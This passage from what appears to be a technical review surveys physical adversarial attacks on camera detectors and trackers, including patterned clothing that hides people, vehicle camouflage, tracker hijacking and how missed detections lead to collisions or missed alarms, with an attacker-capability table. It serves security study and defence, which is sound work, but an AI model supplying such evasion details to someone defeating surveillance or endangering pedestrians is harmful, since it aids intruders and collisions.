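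Interference acts on the camera instead of the scene. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites attacks that use sound, injected signals and the rolling shutter. A rolling-shutter sensor reads an image one row at a time, so a fast-flickering light brightens some rows and leaves others dark. Sound can disturb the motion sensors that some cameras use to steady the picture. The camera then corrects for movement that didn't happen, which blurs the picture. These effects usually spread across the picture or run through it in bands, so they are poorly suited to hiding one pedestrian and may blind the camera instead.

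A triggered pattern stays inactive until the attacker switches it on or the viewing conditions change. The emergency lights in the deliberate attack that Feldman and colleagues describe are a simple example, because someone can turn them on as a particular car approaches. The painted pattern in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* needs no switch because its effect depends on the viewing angle, although it does not hide the vehicle. An inspector who looks at the wrong moment or from the wrong side finds nothing unusual, but the attacker has to get the timing right as well as the pattern.

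Shaped objects meant to defeat LiDAR and clothing meant for thermal cameras are carriers too, but they act on other sensors.

### Patterns on people

The first well-known attempt to hide a person from a detector used a square of cardboard. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé computed a pattern to fool YOLOv2, an early version of the YOLO detectors, and pasted it digitally onto photographs of pedestrians. YOLOv2 then detected only 26 percent of the people it had detected without the pattern. With a square of random noise in the same place, it still detected 87 percent, so covering part of the body accounts for only a small share of the effect.

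The team also printed the pattern, held it in front of the body and filmed the result. The printed card seemed to work well on video, but it had to be in the right place on the body, and the team gave no success rate. One of their trial patterns came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one, so the result was a wrong label rather than a missed detection.

Unlike cardboard, a shirt deforms as its wearer moves. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues computed a pattern by the cardboard method and printed it on a T-shirt, which hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18 percent of frames. Their own design accounted for the deformation and reached 57 percent. That figure comes from 24 videos of two or three people walking, one of them in the shirt. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer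 and also found someone in ordinary clothes. This is a good control because it excludes frames in which the detector was failing regardless of the shirt.

The same pattern succeeded in 74 percent of frames when inserted digitally, but in only 57 percent when printed on a shirt and worn. The 57 percent figure somewhat overstates how well the shirt works. Xu and colleagues discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.7, so a person detected with a confidence of 0.6 counted as hidden. A driving system with a threshold of 0.3, which Wu and colleagues call common, would have kept that box.

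Both of these experiments and the detector are now dated. Huang and colleagues tested a harder and more realistic case, a surveillance camera mounted above head height, at 3 metres indoors and 5 metres outdoors. They filmed people in clothes covered with a pattern computed for YOLOv5n, a small YOLO model from 2020. In 392 of 525 images (74.7 percent, though the paper prints 74.8), the detector's confidence score for a person fell below 0.5. Average confidence dropped from 84 percent in ordinary clothes to 39 percent with the pattern.

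A second set of ten videos separated the results by movement. The detector found people in ordinary clothes every time. In patterned clothes, it found them at these rates:

| Movement | People detected in patterned clothes |
|---|---|
| Creeping | 8% |
| Standing | 9% |
| Running | 16% |
| Turning round | 18% |
| Swinging the arms | 29% |
| Walking | 36% |

Most people walk when they are in front of a camera. At this camera's 25 frames a second, a detection rate of 36 percent means about nine detections a second, although they may come in clusters. Huang and colleagues suggest that moving limbs cover parts of the pattern and expose more of the body's outline. The low detection rate for creeping is more worrying for a site owner, because an intruder can choose to creep.

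These results come from a white-box attack, because Huang and colleagues computed the pattern for the very model they tested.

### When a success is not a disappearance

The usual success rate can also include people whom a car would still avoid. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. A pattern may break the box around a person into several fragments, none of which fits closely enough to count as a match, or it may shrink the box until it covers only the upper body. Standard scoring counts both as misses, even though a box around half a pedestrian is still a reason for a car to brake.

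Cao and colleagues therefore count a person as hidden only if no box overlaps them. In one digital test, the usual measure gave a success rate of 31 percent and theirs gave 25 percent. But their measure also counts a whole image as a success if any one person in it disappears, which gives the attacker many chances in a picture of a crowd. In some of their tests, the new measure gives a higher success rate than the usual one.

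Boxes that cover only part of a person, and so count as misses, don't seem to explain much of the result in *AdvSerial*. In a comparison against YOLOv2, the pattern's success rate was 90 percent whether a box had to match half of the person's outline or only a tenth of it. If partial boxes had produced many of the misses, the rate would have fallen under the looser rule. As a control, the comparison included people wearing plain white, whom the detector missed in 17 percent of cases, so part of any such success rate is the detector's ordinary error.

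### Vehicles seen from above

Cars offer a larger and stiffer surface than shirts. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, placed printed patterns on and around real cars and photographed them from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. One design lay on the roof. The other was a set of strips on the ground around the car, so a driver could park inside the pattern without altering the vehicle. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes the ground design as suitable for stationary settings such as car parks.

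The team compared each car's average score with and without the pattern. On the side street, cars with a roof pattern kept between 20 and 34 percent of their normal score. Results varied more in the car park, where a blue car in the shade kept 21 percent and a white car in the sun kept 75 percent. The same white car had kept only 29 percent in the sun on the side street, where the camera was lower and the pattern had been computed for that site.

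A lower score does not necessarily hide the car. One of the team's cars scored 0.914 without a pattern, so a 25 percent reduction would leave it at about 0.69, still well above the 0.5 threshold they used when preparing the attack. In the digital tests, random patterns also lowered scores, by about half in the car park and by 22 to 29 percent on the side street. The computed patterns lowered scores by 71 to 88 percent, but without the random patterns for comparison, researchers would have attributed that whole drop to the computed design.

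Strips on the ground around a car lowered the detector's score more than a roof pattern when both were pasted into photographs, but the roof pattern worked better on an actual street. Woo and Lee (2026) offer a plausible explanation in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*: the ground design depends on the exact position of the strips relative to the car, so small placement errors or changes of viewpoint disturb it. A roof pattern moves with the car and stays in view from above.

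The physical results in Woo and Lee's June 2026 paper are the measurements that Du and colleagues published in 2021, so they don't confirm the effect a second time. The paper's new results come from simulation, where the ground design again did better than the roof design, reducing scores by an average of 86 percent compared with 73 percent.

Both papers also conclude that preparing a pattern for simulated rain, snow and fog does not help the attacker. Woo and Lee's average scores support this, but by average precision, which accounts for both missed cars and false boxes, their weather-prepared patterns did more damage in every placement they tried. The conclusion therefore depends on which measure is used, and nobody has tested it with printed patterns in real bad weather.

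Du and colleagues had the advantage of knowing the detector completely and having photographed both sites in advance. They present the result as a threat to satellite imagery, but their physical tests used a drone at 60 metres and don't show whether the effect would carry over to satellite images.

There is less evidence on camouflage that covers the whole vehicle. Du and colleagues noted in 2021 that earlier studies of fully covered cars had used only simulators or toy cars. Full coverage keeps some of the pattern visible from every side, but a change to a door panel that lowers the detection score from the front may raise it from the rear. Woo and Lee cite 2025 work by Liang and colleagues that tries to resolve such conflicts between viewpoints. The striped trucks in Ukraine are full-sized, but there are no published measurements from them.

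### What weakens a pattern outside the laboratory

Distance removes detail. The surveillance camera in *AdvSerial* produces images 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 87.6 degrees. Near the middle of such a picture, an object $w$ metres wide at a distance of $d$ metres spans roughly

$$1000 \times \frac{w}{d} \text{ pixels.}$$

A pattern 40 centimetres wide, like the one on the 2019 cardboard, spans about 80 pixels at 5 metres and 13 at 30 metres. Many systems then shrink the picture before detection. At the 416-pixel width Xu and colleagues used, those 13 pixels become 3, too few to preserve any design. Their T-shirt worked well up to about 4 metres, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

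Larger patterns have eased this problem. Huang and colleagues covered most of a person's body with a pattern and filmed them walking from 5 to 30 metres away. The detector's confidence fell steadily with distance, partly because a more distant person appears smaller. The detector then has less visible detail of the real body to use, so a weaker disturbance is enough to hide the person. But in poor light, the detectors also lost people in ordinary clothes 2 to 5 metres sooner. At the far end of the range, they would soon have missed the person even without the patterned clothing.

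Driving cameras make the problem worse for the attacker. Cao and colleagues point out that researchers usually prepare patterns on pictures about 600 pixels wide, in which pedestrians fill much of the frame. Driving pictures are at least 1,200 pixels wide, and the pedestrians in them are often small. When the team prepared patterns for small pedestrians, the average success of a pattern based on YOLOv2 rose from 36 to 48 percent across seven collections of driving images. They inserted these patterns digitally, so the gain has not been tested with printed patterns and a windscreen camera.

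Early garments failed when seen from too wide an angle. The 2019 T-shirt worked up to about 20 degrees off centre but lost much of its effect at 30, where the wearer's body began to cover the print. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with a texture that covers the whole garment, so that some of it faces the camera from any direction. The team made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the cloth and reported that these fooled detectors from several angles.

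Covering the wearer from all sides has reduced this weakness but not removed it. Huang and colleagues filmed a person wearing their clothes from all sides. The version computed for YOLOv5 worked more than 80 percent of the time from the front and sides but less well from some angles behind. Versions for two older detectors failed almost completely in a few rear sectors. In their simulation, the success rate was 95 percent or more across the whole rear half. The tests differed because the simulated camera passed over the wearer's head while the real one filmed from all round, but the simulation again overestimated success.

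Steep views from above also help the defender. In the simulation, the attack's success rate stayed near 100 percent until the camera looked down at about 60 degrees, and it fell to 57 percent when the camera was almost overhead, where the head and shoulders hide the torso. This curve suggests that cameras begin to resist such clothing at a steeper angle than the 45 degrees Huang and colleagues give in their advice to site owners. They also suggest overlapping cameras that see a person from different sides, which the rear-angle results support better.

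Folds matter nearly as much as angle. When the T-shirt's design didn't allow for deforming cloth, its physical success rate fell from 57 to 37 percent. Even with that allowance, sitting down reduced success to 32 percent in a separate test, because the posture hides part of the shirt. Newer work has made progress on this problem. When Huang and colleagues tested patterns on walking people, the detector found 36 percent of those wearing their own pattern and 53 percent of those wearing Hu and colleagues' texture. They ran the comparison themselves, with cameras at the height their pattern was designed for, so an independent test might show a smaller gap.

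Light is harder for an attacker to control. The T-shirt succeeded in 64 percent of frames indoors and 47 percent outdoors. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulations, with the camera looking down at 60 degrees, the pattern computed for YOLOv5 succeeded 35 percent of the time in sunshine and 67 percent on a clear night. But the detector missed 31 percent of people in ordinary clothes at night, compared with 6 percent in the sun, so some of the pattern's success at night was due to darkness. The 35 percent rate in sunshine is far below the near-perfect rate in the team's other simulation at similar angles, which shows how much a success rate depends on the test scene.

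Printing changes a pattern's colours. A screen can show shades that ink on cotton cannot, so a pattern that relies on them loses part of its effect on the fabric. Researchers now measure how colours shift in print, or penalise colours outside the printer's range through the term $R(\delta)$. Recent methods probably handle this factor best, since an attacker can print a sample and check it.

The camera's own processing is harder for an attacker to deal with, because each step can weaken a fine pattern. The software typically fills in missing colour values, reduces noise, sharpens edges, balances colours and compresses the file. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) observed that earlier attacks were designed as if the lens, sensor and software would leave the pattern intact. Its own attacks, which accounted for these stages, had high success rates and could target one type of camera by exploiting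 its particular processing.

According to Woo and Lee, Wei and colleagues showed in 2024 that differences between cameras strongly affect how stable an attack is. An attacker who owns the same camera as the target can therefore do better, while one who doesn't know the camera has an additional way to fail. Wei's team set out to design patterns that work regardless of the camera, so this obstacle is becoming less significant. A site owner shouldn't rely on an unusual camera for protection.

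### What different attackers could realistically do

Most of these obstacles shrink if the attacker can rehearse. Someone who can film the site, buy the same camera and walk past it repeatedly will discover the angles from which the pattern fails. Money matters more for this testing than for the pattern, which is cheap to print. The table applies to an attacker who wants to hide from an ordinary colour camera and does not control the system behind it.

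| Attacker | Realistic now | Possible, with little public evidence | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Buying or printing a garment that lowers detection by some openly available models, at short range and from favourable angles | Crossing a whole site without a detection; hiding a parked car from a drone | No chance to test against the actual camera and detector; walking; views from several sides |
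| Organised group | Filming a site in advance, computing a pattern for it and rehearsing with a similar camera; placing patterns on or around parked vehicles | Projected light at night; patterns switched on for one passing car | Unknown software behind the camera; people who notice the equipment; evidence left at the scene |
| State | Painting whole fleets of vehicles; buying or capturing target systems and testing against them; revising designs as the software changes | Reliable interference with camera sensors; camouflage that works from every direction | Distance and weather; human observers; frequent updates to the other side's detectors |

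## When missed frames become a missed alarm or a collision

A system-level effect is an error of the whole system, such as a collision or a missed alarm, rather than of the detector alone. Cars normally don't act on a single frame, and neither do many alarm systems, so an attack with a high per-frame success rate may do no harm, while one with a modest rate may cause a crash. The outcome depends on how the missed frames are spread over time and, on the road, on how far the car is from the hidden person or vehicle when they occur.

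### How a tracker opens and drops a track

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design of a tracker. The tracker stores each object's position and velocity, predicts where the object will be in the next frame, and looks for a detected box that overlaps the prediction. If it finds one, it uses the box to correct its estimate.

Two settings control when a track begins and ends. The tracker opens a track only after the detector finds the object in $H$ consecutive frames, which filters out stray false detections. It deletes a track only after $R$ consecutive frames without a matching box, so a short gap in detection doesn't end the track. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation of 0.2 seconds for $H$ and 2 seconds for $R$, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. Two open-source driving systems use an $R$ of only 5 or 6 frames, while *Tracklet-Switch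 Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) gives 30 as an example.

When the detector misses someone, the tracker relies on its prediction. If it misses a woman crossing a car park for three frames, the car continues to treat her as present and moving at her last known speed. The prediction gets worse if she stops or turns.

Timing matters because a car needs room to stop. At speed $v$ and with steady braking $a$, it needs a distance of

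$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph, not counting any delay before the brakes act. To cause a collision, a hiding attack has to keep the object off the tracker's list as the car reaches this distance. If the tracker drops a pedestrian at 60 metres and the system detects her again at 40, the car can still stop in time.

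### A worked example

Suppose a car is already tracking a pedestrian and has 30 frames, or one second, before it must brake. The tracker drops her after six consecutive misses, so $R = 6$. Each frame is a miss with probability $p$, independently of the others. Let $f(n)$ be the chance that $n$ frames contain no run of $R$ misses. Then $f(n) = 1$ for $n < R$, $f(R) = 1 - p^R$, and for larger $n$

$$f(n) = f(n-1) - (1-p)\,p^R f(n-R-1).$$

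The subtracted term is the chance that the first such run ends exactly at frame $n$. That requires $R$ misses in a row, a detection just before them, and no earlier run of $R$ misses. The chance that the car loses track of the pedestrian at least once is $1 - f(30)$.

| Share of frames missed | Chance of a dropped track, $R = 6$ | Chance of a dropped track, $R = 40$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 1% | 0 |
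| 60% | 43% | 0 |
| 90% | 99.7% | 0 |

Doubling the miss rate from 30 to 60 percent makes a dropped track about 33 times as likely. If the tracker drops a track only after 40 consecutive misses ($R = 40$), it can't drop one within 30 frames at any miss rate.

Jia and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that ordinary hiding attacks were too weak to matter. With $R = 60$, missing 59 frames out of 60 is not enough, so they concluded that an attack needs a success rate above 98.3 percent. The best road test they knew of, by Zhao and colleagues, had reached 72 percent. The requirement is stricter than that 98.3 percent threshold, because if misses are independent, an attack with that success rate produces 60 misses in a row only about 36 percent of the time.

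### Why misses come in clusters

Misses are rarely independent from frame to frame, so the attack's success rate alone doesn't determine whether the tracker drops the pedestrian. If the detector misses 18 of the 30 frames, or 60 percent, and all 18 are consecutive, a tracker with $R = 6$ will drop her. If the same 18 misses come in runs of three, with two detections after each run, the tracker never drops her.

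Distance is one strong cause of clustering of missed frames. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how often the detector YOLOv5 missed a patterned stop sign as a camera approached, in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* It missed the sign in 96 percent of frames at 30 to 35 metres, 52 percent at 25 to 30 metres, 12 percent at 20 to 25 metres and less than 1 percent at 15 to 20 metres. The average over the whole approach was 41 percent, which poorly describes the miss rate at most distances.

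After dropping a track, the tracker opens a new one once the detector finds the object in $H$ consecutive frames. If $H$ is 4, this takes about 0.13 seconds, in which a car at 35 mph travels 2 metres. Because patterns often fail at close range, the car may well detect the object again before reaching it, though perhaps too late to stop. If a car travelling at 35 mph starts braking hard 15 metres from a pedestrian, it hits her at about 18 mph. If it starts at 10 metres, it hits her at about 25 mph. A collision rate counts both as failures, although the slower impact is much less likely to kill her.

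A new track also starts without a history, so the car has to estimate the pedestrian's speed and direction again, as Uber's software repeatedly had to before the crash in Tempe.

### Stop signs that fooled the detector but not the car

Until Wang and colleagues' 2023 study, researchers had mostly tested hiding attacks on detectors alone. The team reproduced or obtained stop-sign patterns from three earlier attacks, printed them at full size and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4. They divided this range into nine distance bands and measured the detection rate in each from at least 400 frames. They then simulated a complete driving system with a tracker, a planner and controls for steering and speed. In each band, the simulation randomly discarded stop-sign detections to match the detection rate measured on the real road.

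None of the earlier attacks made the car cross the stop line in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, although the strongest had an average success rate of 71 percent against the detector. The patterns worked at distances that did not affect whether the car stopped. At 30 mph, the car needed to brake about 15 metres from the line. With one pattern, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90 percent of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker registered the sign before the car had to brake.

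The 71 percent figure is even less impressive when compared with an unaltered sign. It is a simple average over the nine bands, and YOLOv2, the detector tested, couldn't find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. By the same calculation, an unaltered sign would have a "success rate" of 66 percent, so most of the attack's apparent success came from the detector's poor performance at long range.

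Wang and colleagues identified two flaws in the earlier designs. The designs treated all apparent sizes of the sign as equally common, but a car approaching at a steady speed records most of its frames while the sign is far away and looks small. The designers also hadn't considered which distances determine whether the car stops. Wang and colleagues therefore built SysAdv, which concentrates the attack between the point where the detector can first find the sign and the braking distance. The table compares the earlier patterns with the redesigned ones. Violations are averaged over the speeds at which the car reliably stopped for a clean sign.

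| Detector | Average success over all distances | Success over the distances that matter | Stop-sign violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71% → 88% | 33% → 85% | 0% → 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 53% → 70% | 34% → 66% | 0% → 70% |
| YOLOv5 | 41% → 62% | 27% → 57% | 0% → 63% |

The overall success rate rose by about 20 points, while violations rose by about 70. The first column alone is a poor measure of danger, because the original attack on YOLOv2 scored higher there than the redesigned attack on YOLOv5, yet the original caused no violations and the redesigned one caused them in most runs.

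Wang and colleagues also varied the tracker and the brakes for YOLOv5 at 35 mph. The redesigned attack caused violations in 90 to 100 percent of runs under every setting, including $R = 40$. This differs from the zero in the worked example because the example assumes that the car is already tracking the object. In these runs, the detector missed the sign in every frame beyond 30 metres and in at least 93 percent of frames between 20 and 30 metres. It almost never produced the four consecutive detections needed to open a track, so there was no track to drop and $R$ had no effect. A long memory protects only objects that the system has already found, and the same limitation applies to production cars that remember where they saw a sign.

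Under hard braking, the original attack still caused no violations. With gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, it caused them in 20 to 50 percent of runs. At that deceleration, a car at 35 mph needs about 36 metres to stop, and YOLOv5 detected a clean sign in only a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 metres. The published comparison includes no runs with a clean sign under gentle braking, so some of those violations may be due to the car's limits rather than the attack.

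### Pedestrians in patterned shirts

Wang and colleagues also tested the 2019 adversarial T-shirt, adding the pattern digitally to video of a real person. Unlike the earlier stop-sign attacks, which scored zero, the original T-shirt design caused a collision in about 47 percent of simulated runs. A version redesigned around braking distance caused one in 82 percent. Averages over three detectors, with ten runs for each detector and speed, show how much the collision rate depended on speed.

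| Speed | Collisions with the original shirt | Collisions with the redesigned shirt |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 7% | 57% |
| 30 mph | 53% | 93% |
| 35 mph | 80% | 97% |

A faster car has to recognise the pedestrian from further away, where the patterns work better. Site owners and road authorities can therefore reduce the effect of hiding attacks by setting a low speed limit, without improving the detector.

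These figures probably overstate the danger of the shirt itself. The study gives no collision rate for pedestrians in ordinary clothes, and an old detector may also miss some of those pedestrians. With YOLOv5, the newest of the three detectors, the original shirt caused collisions in 23 percent of runs. Wang and colleagues also followed the setup of the original T-shirt study, so their simulated car may have used the same high confidence threshold. In addition, a digital pattern usually works better than a printed one.

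The simulation also treated misses as independent within each distance band. If real misses came in clusters, the car would lose existing tracks more often, but it would also get more unbroken runs of detections that could open new tracks. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

The study is partly dated, since all the detectors are from 2020 or earlier. The attacker had full knowledge of them, and the driving took place in a simulator. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on real vehicles remains unclear. The method is the lasting contribution because it shows that testing the same pattern against a detector and against a complete driving system can produce opposite results.

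### Attacks on the tracker

An attacker who can't hide an object for two seconds may be able to cause a tracking error in a few frames. Jia and colleagues call this tracker hijacking. A pattern makes the detector lose the object's true box and report one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the existing track and updates the track as if the object had started to move sideways. When the attack stops and the detector finds the object in its true position, the track has moved too far away to match.

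The error then outlasts the attack, because the false track can survive for another $R$ frames and the real object has no track until the detector has found it in $H$ consecutive frames. If the false track shows the car in front leaving the lane, the vehicle behind may continue as if the road were clear. It may also brake unnecessarily if the false track shows a parked car moving into the lane.

In Jia and colleagues' tests, hijacking took two to three frames on average. With three attacked frames, it succeeded almost every time, whereas erasing the box succeeded at most 25 percent of the time. They picked 20 short video clips by hand from 100 and changed the images digitally. They counted an attack as successful if the object no longer matched any existing track when it was detected again, so they measured lost tracks, not collisions. With their recommended settings, the real object goes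 missing for about 0.2 seconds after the attack, during which a car at 35 mph travels 3 metres. That could matter to a car following closely, but it would rarely cause a crash on its own.

*Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Wang, 2024) describes a physical version of hijacking that uses a screen on the back of a vehicle. It also describes SlowTrack, which overloads the tracker so that its results arrive late. In two simulated scenarios, SlowTrack led to crashes in 70 percent of runs, compared with 30 percent for earlier delaying attacks. SlowTrack isn't a hiding attack, because the object can remain detected throughout, but the car still reacts too late, as it would if it had detected a pedestrian late. At 35 mph, a car travels nearly 8 metres during a half-second delay, which is more than a third of its hard-braking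 distance.

Some defences look for the sudden jumps and gaps that such attacks leave in a track.

### Driving models that skip the separate tracker

End-to-end driving systems, which plan directly from images, may have no $H$ or $R$ for an attacker to beat. The ideal test for these systems is closed-loop, meaning that each action the car takes changes what its cameras record next.

Closed-loop tests can make a seemingly strong attack look weak. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested a flower pattern on pedestrians' shirts that was meant to make a simulated car see a stop sign. A single pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, although the pattern did push the car's perception towards a stop sign. Two people standing together, each wearing half of a larger pattern, also failed to stop it. When the two walked along with the car and stayed in its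 view, it stopped in up to half of the runs. The pattern also worked when the team enlarged a single pedestrian to an unrealistic size.

This is an appearing attack, so its success rate can't be applied to hiding. But the result fits the worked example, where an error also has to last before it affects the car. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier clothing attack, which was meant to make a driving model speed up and hit a pedestrian. In that test, the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road and faced the car, so the large pattern stayed in view for longer than it would on a person at the roadside.

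Brief errors may do more damage in some driving models. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, attacked only the cameras of two driving models in simulation. They blurred the images, added stripes or inserted ghost objects, either in every frame or at intervals. Even intermittent attacks could cause severe failures, and in the worst case the driving score fell by 99 percent.

That score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light. A car that stops after 1 percent of the route without hitting anyone loses about 99 percent of a perfect score, and so does a car that finishes the route but hits seven pedestrians. A steep fall in the score therefore shows that the car drove badly, but not that it hit anyone.

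*Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against driving planners on recorded journeys and reports outcomes closer to a collision. For one planner, the share of cases in which the planned path came dangerously close in time to a collision rose from 4.9 to 22.8 percent. The same kind of patch affected another planner much less. A high attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean more collisions. In a test on a single journey, a random texture had a 100 percent success rate against one model but didn't raise any model's collision rate.

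The effect of an attack is also harder to measure when the model drives poorly without one. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that combine images with reasoning in language. In closed-loop tests, successful attacks added about three or four collisions. One model often left the road even without an attack, and a disturbance sometimes replaced one failure with another. With so few extra collisions and such an unreliable baseline, the results are little help in estimating how often an attack would cause a crash on the road.

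Researchers still test attacks on single images. *PhysPatch* (2025) evaluated patches against general image-and-language models using only the first frame of each of 1,000 driving scenes. *MetAdv* (2025) allows a fuller test, with a closed-loop platform that includes camouflage on objects and can connect to real vehicles. None of the attacks in the closed-loop tests from 2026 was designed to hide a pedestrian, so Wang and colleagues' older simulation remains the most direct evidence on hiding pedestrians.

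### Emergency braking and the human driver

A car whose main software misses a pedestrian may still have automatic emergency braking. Unlike a robotaxi, a car with driver assistance also has a person at the wheel. A hiding attack by definition leaves the object recognisable to humans, so an attentive driver can defeat it.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, measured how much these safeguards help. Their attack altered the live video inside the car so that the cruise control overestimated the distance to the vehicle ahead. The attack tampers with data rather than hiding the vehicle, but the study is useful because it included both emergency braking and a simulated driver.

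| Safeguards in the simulation | Crashes |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Driver and other safety checks, with emergency braking off or using the altered video | 82.6% |
| Driver, other safety checks and emergency braking with its own untouched camera | 48.7% |

The emergency braking system, which had its own camera, activated in every run, but often too late. The attack changed the car's speed gradually, so the system detected the emergency later. Cruder attacks were much less successful. One caused 534 crashes in 1,000 runs without safeguards, but none with them.

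A separate camera may not give the same benefit against a printed pattern. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the second camera was safe because the attacker had tampered with only one video stream. A patterned jacket is visible to every camera that points at it, so a second camera helps only if it has a different view or feeds a different detector.

The simulated driver also only roughly represents a real one. In one series of runs, the driver took over when the change to the camera image exceeded a set size. The attack never succeeded at the most sensitive setting, and it succeeded in 20 percent of runs at a slightly less sensitive one. But a real driver looks through the windscreen and would not see the altered image, so they would have to notice that the car was failing to slow down.

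The team also tested the attack on a real car as it approached a dummy vehicle made of plastic pipe. The car hit the dummy even though its emergency braking had activated. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact, but Zhou and colleagues put the average driver's reaction time at 2.5 seconds. A driver who waits for the warning will therefore probably react too late, though one already watching the road may have more time.

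### When a surveillance system misses someone

An alarm system can catch an intruder at any moment of the crossing, whereas a car must detect a pedestrian before a particular point. The alarm's strictness depends mainly on how many detections it requires, so $H$ matters more than $R$.

Suppose a camera films an intruder for ten seconds at 25 frames a second, or 250 frames. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the detector found people walking in patterned clothes in 36 percent of frames. The table gives the chance of an alarm at that detection rate and at two lower ones, assuming detections are independent across frames.

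| Frames with a detection | Alarm after one detection | Alarm after four in a row | Alarm after six in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | almost 100% | 94% | 29% |
| 10% | almost 100% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 92% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If one detection triggers the alarm, an intruder whom the detector misses in 99 percent of frames still sets it off in more than nine out of ten attempts. If the system needs six detections in a row, the walking intruder usually gets through, even though the detector finds him about 90 times. Owners often choose stricter rules to avoid false alarms from animals and shadows, but these rules also make hiding attacks easier.

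When the intruder turns and the pattern faces away from the camera, the detector may find him in many consecutive frames. This clustering makes an alarm more likely here, so the last two columns probably understate the chance of one.

If a camera records continuously, an intruder the detector missed is still visible in the recording, and a guard who later discovers a theft can watch it. The recording is less helpful if the guard searches it with software that lists only the moments when it detected a person. As Dela Cruz and colleagues note, a detector may also trigger the recording. A missed detection can then leave no footage.

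Other cameras give the system more chances to detect an intruder. If three cameras each miss him on half of his crossings, and their failures are independent, all three miss him on one crossing in eight. Cameras with the same detector and a similar view tend to fail together, so the benefit is smaller.

Tracking creates another risk because many surveillance tasks depend on following the same person from frame to frame. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) distinguishes hijacking, which breaks a person's track, from identity switching, which gives the person a different identity. The 2021 Tracklet-Switch attack caused identity switches between pedestrians.

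An alarm may be set to sound when someone stays near a door for more than a minute. If the tracker gives a man a new identity every 40 seconds, the timer keeps restarting and the alarm never sounds, even if the detector finds him in almost every frame. Identity errors can also harm other people. If the tracker swaps two people's identities as they pass each other, an operator following a suspect may end up following a stranger.

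Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that lasting identity errors can matter more than a detector's brief lapses. The argument is sound for systems that follow people or time how long they stay, but much weaker for a fence alarm that responds to any person. Researchers tested Tracklet-Switch on standard pedestrian video datasets and measured tracking errors, not missed alarms. The tests did not include alarm rules, so they don't show how often such an attack would defeat the alarms at a working site.

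## What an attacker must know, and how attacks fare on deployed products

In most of the attacks described so far, researchers had the target detector on their own computers, but an intruder or saboteur usually faces a product whose software the manufacturer keeps secret. Researchers disagree about how much this secrecy protects the product, and so about how much knowledge a threat model should assume the attacker has.

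### Should a threat model assume full knowledge?

One reason to assume a white-box attacker is that anyone can download a YOLO detector. If a camera maker uses one unchanged, an attacker can get the same model.

Closed products can also leak. In September 2026, hackers took down a roadside camera and copied the data inside it, according to The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026). If a camera's protection depends on a secret model, one leak exposes every site that uses that model. It is therefore safer to design for an attacker who knows everything about the system, as Kerckhoffs' principle recommends.

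The objection is that few real attackers have such knowledge. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) point out that the popular sign-recognition systems in cars are closed, and that nobody has found an effective general way to reverse-engineer them. A stolen copy also goes out of date when the manufacturer updates the model, and a pattern prepared for one camera may fail on another.

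If a white-box attack fails, attackers who know less about the detector should fail too, so failure is the most useful result for a defender. A black-box test is most informative when the attack succeeds, because that shows an outsider can do it, whereas a failure may only mean that the testers picked the wrong pattern.

| What the attacker has | How they could get it | What a test with this access is good for |
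|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Open software, a leak or extraction from a product | Finding the worst case and comparing defences |
| The product itself | Buying, renting or borrowing it | Estimating what a patient group could do to that product |
| Only similar models | Downloading public detectors | Estimating what someone could do without rehearsing |

An attacker who buys or rents a product can test several patterns on it before an attack and keep whichever works. This access doesn't reveal the model's parameters, but the attacker can choose a pattern without knowing why it works.

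### Why a pattern can work on an unfamiliar detector

Black-box transfer is possible partly because many detectors learn from the same public photographs and share parts of their design, so a pattern that disturbs one may disturb another.

A simplified calculation shows why the effect is often too weak. Suppose the attacker changes the picture by a small amount $\epsilon$, in the direction that lowers the score fastest on their own model. If $g_T$ is the gradient of the target's score and $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients, the target's score changes by about

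$$\Delta S_T \approx -\epsilon\,\lVert g_T\rVert \cos\theta.$$

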